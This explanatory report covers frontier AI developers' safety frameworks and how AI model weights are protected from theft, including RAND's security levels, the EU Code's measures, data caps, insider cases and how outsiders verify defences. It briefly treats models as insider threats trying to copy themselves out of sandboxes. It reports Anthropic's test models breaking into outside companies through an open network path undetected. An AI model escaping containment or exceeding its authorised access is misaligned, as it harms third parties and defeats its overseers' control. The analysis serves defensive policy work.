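OpenAI sets deadlines for its other protections according to the threats they address. High security must be in place during development, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, while safeguards against misuse by customers aren't required until release. At the higher Critical level, OpenAI requires all the protections during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

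Anthropic's table of capabilities has four thresholds, which cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, sabotage by misaligned AI, and the automation of research. None covers cyber capabilities. The policy does not require a particular set of protections before training, internal use or release. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release.

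### A model reaches OpenAI's highest level

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical level in August 2026. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can develop working exploits for zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

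OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and allowed some other work to continue. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. With that pause, the company was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

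By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had built a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a web file. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release but planned to restrict advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. The company released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

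It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt. On 7 August the rating was provisional, and the framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model that is only forecast to reach Critical. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had described what the safeguards must do. But OpenAI decides whether the standard it has specified is good enough, so it can end a halt by writing a standard that it considers adequate.

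The standard OpenAI described in September is also quite general. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the announcement gave no pass mark, so readers could not tell how close Astra had come to failing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and so committed the company to little.

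Even so, the rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to keep its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has since set out separate protections for research, internal use and release.

### Commitments that companies have loosened

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had a much firmer rule. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

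Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that a careful company that stopped alone might leave the field to less careful ones, lose its ability to do safety research, and make the world less safe. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

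The argument has some force, since one company's pause doesn't make a rival's model safer. However, developers could use it to justify continuing at almost any level of risk as long as a competitor looked worse. Anthropic tries to limit this problem with promises that depend on what its rivals do. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay its work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument for their models, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own work until it does.

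Those promises may seldom apply, because rivals keep much of the relevant information secret. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to know whether the conditions hold. The policy leaves it free to pause for other reasons, as it did in November 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, which is the main thing the 2023 rule was meant to prevent.

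OpenAI has a narrower provision of this kind. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition requires little if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

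Other revisions changed the tests and the attackers that companies plan for. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish its policy's sixfold buffer below each threshold. Its new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse, and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. The first point is reasonable, but the second is less reassuring because uncertainty about the tests is also the best reason for having a buffer.

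In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It considered this needlessly complex because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. Two months later it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against any sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. That argument depends on the thief keeping the weights private, since an insider who published them would give everyone an unguarded model.

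When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks, saying that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and often needed solutions from society as a whole. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a category for further research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

### Separate documents for the law

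These omissions would be a problem for a company that relied on its voluntary framework to comply with the EU's Code, which requires companies to address those risks. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the Code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach.

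OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, can be narrower than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The legal document's risk process applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level, even if it never intends to release the model.

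This division could matter in court because California's penalties for broken promises apply to the framework published under SB 53. A promise made only in a voluntary policy may be harder to enforce, though the state's ban on misleading statements might still apply. Anyone comparing companies' promises therefore needs to check which document each promise appears in.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

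*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 percent.

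Nearly all the companies were weakest in the same areas. They generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks that nobody had yet identified. The study graded documents, so a low score does not prove that a company's defences are poor, but it does mean that outsiders have few commitments to hold the company to. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which came after the scoring, further weakened its conditions for pausing, although its Risk Reports give readers more information about the remaining risks.

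In an earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to judge 27 mitigation measures. The experts' specialities included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Three measures received more than 60 percent agreement in all four risk areas studied: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. More than 40 percent of respondents also included these measures in their preferred combinations.

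The survey recorded opinions, and the respondents could not observe how well most of these measures would work on the models of 2026. Their preference for outside scrutiny is still notable because the companies' promises on this are heavily qualified. OpenAI will have third parties test a model's capabilities if it decides that a launch warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model past the company's automated-research threshold and has redactions that would stop readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review in other cases. Anthropic also commissions a check about once a year on whether it has followed its main procedures, but that reviewer does not judge whether the procedures made its models safe.

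## What cyber defences would keep a model from being stolen?

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can never enforce its safeguards on that copy, and the thief avoids the cost of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, quotes training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

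RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and produces unusual traffic, and most employees can do their jobs without reading the raw files. The model's design is much smaller, and an engineer could steal it by memorising it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights. They range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. The experts scored how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND then generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it stops. Eight of the attacks are probably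 feasible only for the top two classes, so a company concerned only about criminals can ignore them.

Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside penetration tests |
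| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | No direct reading of weights, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation or purpose-built hardware, eight independent layers |

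SL2 is mostly good, ordinary corporate security applied without gaps. It does not protect against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at that level. To guard against insiders at SL3, the company has researchers use the weights through software that makes copying difficult, for example by accepting text and returning only the model's output. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights.

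At SL4, the company also distrusts ordinary software and general-purpose hardware, because a state may know of many flaws that the makers have not found. The company builds its most important limits into hardware, so that an intruder who takes over a computer cannot switch them off. RAND suggests a security team of about 100 people, up from about two dozen at SL3.

A layer of defence counts as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND treats the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system.

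RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Much of the difficulty is that customers reach a commercial model over the internet. RAND offered two designs. In one, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, and at most 50 gigabytes of data may leave per month, which suits training and research but not a public service. In the other, the weights sit inside tamper-proof hardware that can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. This design could support a public service, but somebody would first have to develop the hardware.

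The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 defences would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a major state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore a compromise between expert opinions, and a company that meets every SL4 requirement has no guarantee of stopping a state. The lists of defences are more dependable for finding gaps, since a single gap may be enough for an attacker to steal the model. For example, encrypting the main copy of a model achieves little if a forgotten backup on another server is unprotected.

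### Progress towards the top levels

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest security level, SL5, into defences a company could build. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is meant to protect against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

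In the draft's design, a company trains its most sensitive models and uses them internally on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay there in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only code the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. The design is mainly for a company close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more inside the company than as a product.

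The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but there are several obstacles. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the protection of data in memory depends partly on the host computer's processor, and commercial security designs for AI chips do not cover physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add the missing protections. Companies also lack a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has poisoned, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

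Outsiders have little evidence of each developer's current security level. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated informally that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. RAND describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company cannot simply show a certificate.

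The companies' published targets in 2026 fit Thiergart's estimate fairly well. Google DeepMind's first biological and cyber thresholds call for roughly SL2, and Anthropic's ASL-3 controls exclude sophisticated insiders. Targets don't show what security a company has achieved, but it would be surprising if companies with these targets could reliably keep out a foreign intelligence service that made their weights a priority.

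### Network and storage defences in the EU's Code

Appendix 4 of the EU's Code of Practice lists security measures for its signatories, many of which resemble RAND's.

Appendix 4.1 covers the company's general network. Multi-factor login means a stolen password is not enough to get in. Each device must identify itself before joining the network, and under a "zero trust" design a device is not treated as safe just because it is inside the office. Email filters catch some of the messages that trick employees into giving up passwords or opening infected files. Rules on removable media make it harder to bring in malicious software on a USB stick, and regular updates close flaws that attackers already know about. A company with an ordinary customer database should also take all of these measures.

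Appendix 4.2 sets out protections for unreleased weights wherever they are stored or in use. A secure register lists every device and location that holds a copy, so that the company does not leave a copy unguarded after an experiment. Access controls on those devices restrict copying, and the company receives an alert if someone copies weights to a device it does not manage.

The Code's encryption measure covers weights in storage and in transit. It puts the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores them separately from the computer's ordinary files. A thief who takes only the storage drives can't decrypt the weights, but could if the keys were in a file on the same drives.

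A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, however, so an intruder who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them. The Code has two measures for this stage:

- The company decrypts weights only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory, so no readable copy remains on a disk for someone to find later.
- Where appropriate, it uses confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the processor handles the data and can prove what code it is running. Someone who has taken over the rest of the computer should then be unable to read the weights.

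RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important. But RAND noted in 2024 that the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. The Code therefore also has companies restrict who may enter their data centres and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices.

### Hardened interfaces

Appendix 4.3 requires the company to explicitly authorise every person and program that needs to use the weights, and to check the list at least every six months. These checks remove access for researchers who have changed teams and programs that nobody uses any more, because an attacker could use that access to reach the weights. An unneeded permission could still last for almost six months, so a careful company would also remove access on the day someone changes jobs.

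The security team must also review the software that connects to the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight on request. It seems harmless, but an engineer could call it repeatedly until it had returned every weight. Hardening the interface means removing functions like this or limiting how much data they can return. The Code also tells companies to limit the number of people whose access bypasses the hardened interfaces, but gives no figure.

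### A fixed level or the company's own goal

The Code's minimum is protection against insiders and a well-funded group of professional hackers, who closely resemble the attackers that RAND's SL3 should stop. But Appendix 4 does not require SL3 or any other RAND level, and each company sets its own Security Goal above the minimum.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, March 2025) aims to make clear to companies how to meet each measure and to let the Code adapt quickly as technology changes. Requiring a fixed RAND security level would make the measures clearer, but letting companies set their own goals would make the Code easier to adapt.

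The freedom to depart from RAND's list lets a company with unusual systems use a defence that works better for them than the listed one. Samwald and colleagues also include confidential computing, which RAND introduces only at SL4, so a rule fixed to RAND's SL3 list might have been weaker in that respect.

Without a fixed scale of security levels, regulators have no common standard for comparing developers. RAND warned that organisations without one "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires. Two companies with equally dangerous models could plan for different attackers, and both could claim to have met their goals. The minimum requirement prevents the worst version of this problem, so the lack of a scale matters most for the most capable models. With a fixed scale, regulators could specify that a model above a certain threshold needs security level 4 (SL4),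 whether or not its developer expects an attack by a state.

### How a cap on outgoing data slows a thief

Output rate limiting is the one defence in Appendix 4.3 whose effect a reader can calculate. Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes:

size = 10¹² weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes

time to copy = size ÷ maximum outgoing rate

If hardware limits the outgoing rate to 1 megabyte a second, copying a 2-terabyte model takes about 23 days. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes about 231 days. This gives defenders weeks or months to notice the theft and cut the connection.

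This optimistically assumes that the thief needs every weight at full precision. RAND notes that a model can still perform reasonably well if each weight is rounded to 4 bits, a quarter of the original size. Many models also consist of "experts", parts that handle different inputs, and RAND considers it possible that a thief could gain dangerous capabilities from about a quarter of the weights. The last column of the table uses RAND's example limit for SL4, which allows data equal to at most 5 percent of the weights' total size to leave in a year. For this model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second.

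| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 MB a second | At 100 KB a second | At 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, full precision | 2 TB | 23 days | 231 days | 20 years |
| All weights, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 6 days | 58 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each | 125 GB | 1.4 days | 14 days | 15 months |

RAND advises companies to assume that a useful copy of a model could be a tenth of its size in memory or smaller, and to set the cap on outgoing data accordingly. Smaller models also need tighter caps. At 1 megabyte a second, an attacker could copy Heron's 300 billion weights in only about a week, even at full precision.

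The calculation also assumes that the cap covers every way data can leave. Someone could carry a copy out on a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive or send it over an uncapped backup link. Individual users' allowances can also add up. One of RAND's suggestions for SL3 is to allow each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take the 4-bit copy in ten months.

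A cap on outgoing data does little against distillation, because a thief can train another model on a limited number of well-chosen answers from the original. The new model would probably be worse than the original, but it could still be dangerous.

A cap on the rate at which data can leave also limits how many legitimate users the company can serve. If one character takes one byte and a customer receives 200 characters a second, a cap of 1 megabyte a second supports 5,000 customers at once, while the cap in RAND's SL4 example supports 16. The company could run many isolated copies, each with its own cap, but a thief who got into several could take a different part of the weights from each.

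Some of RAND's experts considered a cap on outgoing data extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, a strict cap looks practical for an internal research model with short text outputs, but very hard to combine with a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues propose caps for enclaves that serve internal users, and note that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need.

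### Insiders

An employee may already have legitimate access to the weights. Under Appendix 4.4 of the Code, companies must run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably obtain it. These checks make it harder for a rival or a foreign government to place someone inside the company, but they reveal little about whether an employee will turn against it later.

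The Code requires training in how to recognise and report insider threats. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of the cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

The Code treats models as possible insider threats, so companies must run them in sandboxes, such as virtual machines. These make it hard for a model that tries to copy itself out to reach its own weights or an outside network, though they can fail, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Companies must also check training data for signs of tampering, which could sabotage the model.

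In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device at the company. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI found the device on 30 September, plugged into a USB port behind a conference room television. Security footage showed the engineer near the room about half a dozen times that month, though he was not authorised to enter it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says recorded him checking behind the television.

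The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The engineer's lawyer says the official is related to the engineer's wife by marriage. Prosecutors do not explain in the criminal complaint what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings, so the case does not establish that a government was behind the device.

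OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, though, he was after the company's methods, which encryption and data caps do not protect because engineers know them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that an employee can give away some of a company's most valuable methods in a brief conversation. The report lists 44 ways to steal such methods and proposes a separate scale of five security levels for protecting them. A thief who learns a method must still pay for the chips and data to train a model with it, so the immediate danger is smaller than with stolen weights, but the method could help a rival catch up.

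Physical security would have mattered more in this case. For SL3, RAND suggests thoroughly searching sites that hold weights for unauthorised devices about once a month. OpenAI said the engineer had planted the device only a few days before the company found it, so a monthly search could easily have missed it. Thiergart and colleagues would ban microphones, cameras and wireless devices from any area where staff handle protected information. A ban would make a hidden recorder easier to recognise, but someone would still have to look behind the television to find it.

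In the more familiar kind of insider case, someone copies files. A March 2024 indictment accused a Google engineer of copying AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with companies in China, according to the US Department of Justice. Copying alerts and limits on outgoing data address this kind of theft much more directly.

### The cost to research

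Researchers have to give up some convenience from SL3 onwards. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings gives users full access to the weights, which would break the SL3 rules. A company would have to rebuild these tools or move the work to an isolated room. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people need access. Some said the weights could not be secure unless access was limited to the low tens of people, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

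SL4 also slows routine work. RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours before any change to the software that handles the weights, so that several people have time to spot a malicious one. The security team can also veto decisions about products and the workplace. At SL5, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

AI companies would find it difficult to copy government security methods. Thiergart argued in 2025 that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that compartmentalising information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, so a company that hired only people eligible for clearance could lose some of its best researchers. The draft SL5 standard instead has five tiers of private vetting, with the deepest checks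 for people closest to the weights. Even those people would have to work in pairs in the most sensitive areas.

The largest technical burden may be on training across several sites. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves in different buildings and requires any transfer above the data cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make such training infeasible, and suggest a speculative alternative in which sites doing reinforcement learning exchange updates once a day on physical media. A developer that now relies on fast links between data centres would have to redesign its training or put all the machines in one place.

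The company bears nearly all of these costs, while much of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be attacked with a stolen model. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on security. This is a strong argument for a legal minimum, but a weaker one for requiring SL5 of every company, because a model with modest capabilities does not justify a sealed building and slower research.

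Timing complicates any rule that links security to a threshold. Secure buildings and new chip features take years to develop, but a developer may learn that its model has crossed a threshold only after training has begun. If SL5 became compulsory then, the developer could comply only by stopping work on the model, perhaps for years. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to start on the slow parts now, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

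## How can an outsider verify those cyber defences?

A company that claims to cap outgoing data at 1 megabyte a second might have no cap, a cap that fails in use, or a working cap that a skilled thief could get around. An outsider needs a different method to rule out each of these.

A reviewer can check whether the cap on outbound data rates exists by reading the company's network plans and configuration files, interviewing the engineers who run the system, or relying on a certificate from somebody who has already done so. A tester can check whether the cap works by trying to exceed it and seeing whether the hardware blocks the transfer. Checking whether it would stop the attacker the company has in mind is much harder, because somebody has to attack the whole company with roughly that attacker's skills, money and time. A good team might bypass the cap by finding a backup link that it does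 not cover.

Companies can be wrong even about whether a defence exists. During tests in 2026, Anthropic's models broke into outside companies' systems. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the models reached the internet through a path someone had accidentally left open, and mistook what they found for part of the exercise. A reviewer who read only the plans for the test environment might well have concluded that it was isolated. A tester could have checked by trying to load an outside website from inside it.

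### General security certificates

Business customers often ask a supplier for one of two general security credentials. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to them, chooses controls, and shows an accredited auditor that it keeps this process going. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller checks in between. SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditors also sample records from several months to see whether the company operated those controls.

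Both are good at catching carelessness. For example, an auditor might sample the accounts of forty people who have left the company and find that three can still log in, which alerts the company to a real problem.

These two credentials leave out most of what matters for preventing the theft of weights, though. The company largely chooses the scope of the audit, so a certificate might cover the service it sells and omit the cluster where it trains its next model. Neither credential specifies what kind of attacker the defences must stop, and a payroll company and a frontier AI developer can hold the same one. Neither requires a register of every copy of the weights or a limit on outgoing data. The auditors mostly inspect evidence and do not try to steal anything. A company that cannot pass such an audit is very unlikely to be at SL3, but passing is only weak evidence that a company has reached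 that level.

### Proof from the hardware

An audit report describes the past, while hardware attestation lets an outsider check what software a particular machine has loaded. It works roughly like this:

1. The chipmaker builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. As the computer starts, it calculates a hash of each program before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program changes. The chip combines each hash with a running value, so that the final value depends on everything the computer loaded and in what order.
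3. The outsider sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the final value. The random number stops the company from replaying an answer it recorded before it changed the software.
4. The outsider checks the signature, then compares the value with the one that the approved software should produce.

The second step uses a simple formula:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

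An outsider could use attestation to confirm that a machine in one of the draft SL5 standard's weight enclaves had started with the approved code, without taking the company's word for it.

A valid signature identifies the software but does not show that it is secure. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an intruder read the weights, the machine will still pass. The outsider must therefore examine the code first or trust someone who has. In many designs the value covers only what the machine loaded at startup, so an intruder who later takes over a running program may leave no trace in it.

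The outsider also learns nothing about machines not on the list. A company could have a thousand servers pass the check and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on another one. The check could also miss an open network path like the one in Anthropic's test environment, if the mistake is in equipment that the signed value does not cover.

Physical access is a particular difficulty because anyone who extracts the signing key from a chip can produce false answers. This matters much more when the outsider suspects the company itself of lying than when the outsider is checking for thieves, because the company has physical access to the machines every day, while thieves would first have to get into the building.

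### The assurance measures in Appendix 4.5

Appendix 4.5 of the EU's Code of Practice covers how a company gains assurance that its security measures work. It includes external reviews, red-teaming, bug bounties, personnel integrity tests, intrusion detection and response teams.

In an external security review, specialists from outside the company examine its defences. They can establish that controls exist and find errors that the company's own staff have stopped noticing. The review's value depends on what they are allowed to see. Reviewers who see only a slide presentation about the servers that store the model's weights can confirm little more than that the defences it describes are sensible.

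Red-teaming tests the defences in use. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and usually shows the company where to start repairs. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the defences work, for statistical reasons explained below.

A bug bounty pays members of the public who find and report flaws. It brings in far more people than a company could hire, with different habits and tools, and it can run indefinitely. But participants can mostly reach only systems that face the internet, so a bounty reveals little about an isolated weight server. A month with few reports might mean that the defences are strong or that the rewards are too low. Somebody working for an intelligence service would also keep a valuable flaw secret however much the company offered.

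To test personnel integrity, the company might have a stranger offer an engineer money for a password and see whether the engineer reports it. If several engineers don't report the offer, that suggests the company's training is inadequate. A pass is harder to interpret, because someone who refuses a stranger's money may still give in to a threat against a relative, which no employer could ethically simulate. Frequent tests could also make staff resentful, and resentful staff are an insider risk.

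Intrusion detection software defends devices and networks by watching them for suspicious activity, and its records are evidence that an outsider can inspect. A log with no alarms could mean that nobody broke in or that nobody noticed. For example, Anthropic's models entered three companies undetected, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026). A reviewer can learn more from the logs by having testers act suspiciously at times the security staff do not know in advance, then counting how many of those actions raised an alarm.

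The same exercise can test the team that responds to alarms by measuring the time from the first suspicious action to the moment the team cuts the connection. In the fastest of the earlier examples, the thief needed 1.4 days to copy the model, so a team that took two days to react would lose it even if the data cap and the alarms both worked.

Samwald and colleagues also require each signatory to assess its whole framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The signatory must consider separately whether the framework is adequate for its models' risks and whether it has followed the framework. It must do this sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become less adequate or that it is following the framework less closely, for example because a security measure has become much less effective. Because signatories assess themselves, outsiders benefit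 mainly if they can see the evidence.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a red team makes ten independent attacks on the company that developed Heron, and every one fails. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, by setting that chance to 5 percent:

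(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A company whose defences fail against 26 percent of attacks would still have a 5 percent chance of stopping ten test attacks in a row.

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger numbers of attacks, dividing 3 by the number gives nearly the same answer. Few companies would commission 59 serious attacks. Even a 5 percent success rate is poor protection against a persistent thief, who would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

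If one of the attacks succeeds, the company will repair the flaw, and the earlier results will no longer describe the current system. Strictly speaking, the count should then start again, but a reviewer would probably give some credit for earlier tests of parts that the repair didn't change.

Testing each layer separately can make better use of the same effort. RAND's SL4 requires four independent layers of defence. If forty attacks on the whole system all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. If testers instead make ten attacks on each layer and all fail, the upper limit for each layer is about 35.5 percent (at a stricter confidence level, so that all four limits hold together with 95 percent confidence). A thief has to get through all four layers, which gives a combined limit of 0.355⁴, or about 1.6 percent. That figure is meaningless if the layers don't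 fail independently, for example because one administrator's password opens all four.

### Why real tests are weaker than the arithmetic

Real attacks are rarely independent either. A team tends to use the same tools and ideas in each attempt, against the same firewall, so a firewall that stopped the first attack would probably also stop the next nine. Ten attacks that use only three different approaches provide about as much evidence as three attacks, which leaves a possible success rate of up to 63 percent. Hiring several teams that do not share notes helps, though people who trained in the same profession will still overlook some of the same things.

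Unlike the attackers who matter most, the testers are also bound by a contract, a deadline and the law. They cannot blackmail an engineer, spend three years placing a spy in the company, or tamper with chips at a supplier's factory. A state's hackers may also know of flaws that nobody else has found, and would have little reason to reveal them in an exercise.

Fully imitating the attacks that the defences are meant to stop would be too expensive. The outside attack in the Code's minimum Security Goal costs up to €1 million, so 59 faithful copies of it could cost €59 million. The draft SL5 standard describes a $1 billion attack, and nobody is likely to pay for even one test on that scale.

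Testers can make up some of the difference by starting with an advantage. The company can give them its network plans, its source code and an ordinary employee's account, on the assumption that a state would eventually obtain these. If the testers still cannot reach the weights, the result is much more reassuring than a failed attack from outside. But there is no settled method for judging how large an advantage is equivalent to a state's resources. For an SL4 or SL5 claim, a reviewer therefore has to combine test results with an argument about why the design should hold against attacks that nobody has tried.

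### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Four former employees of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral worked under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers test its systems and report what they find. Such a programme is a general invitation, whereas a company that commissions a test usually agrees the team, date and targets in advance.

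The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as administration and sales. Cathedral's draft report says that they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which it said held some business contact details and basic user account records. It said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

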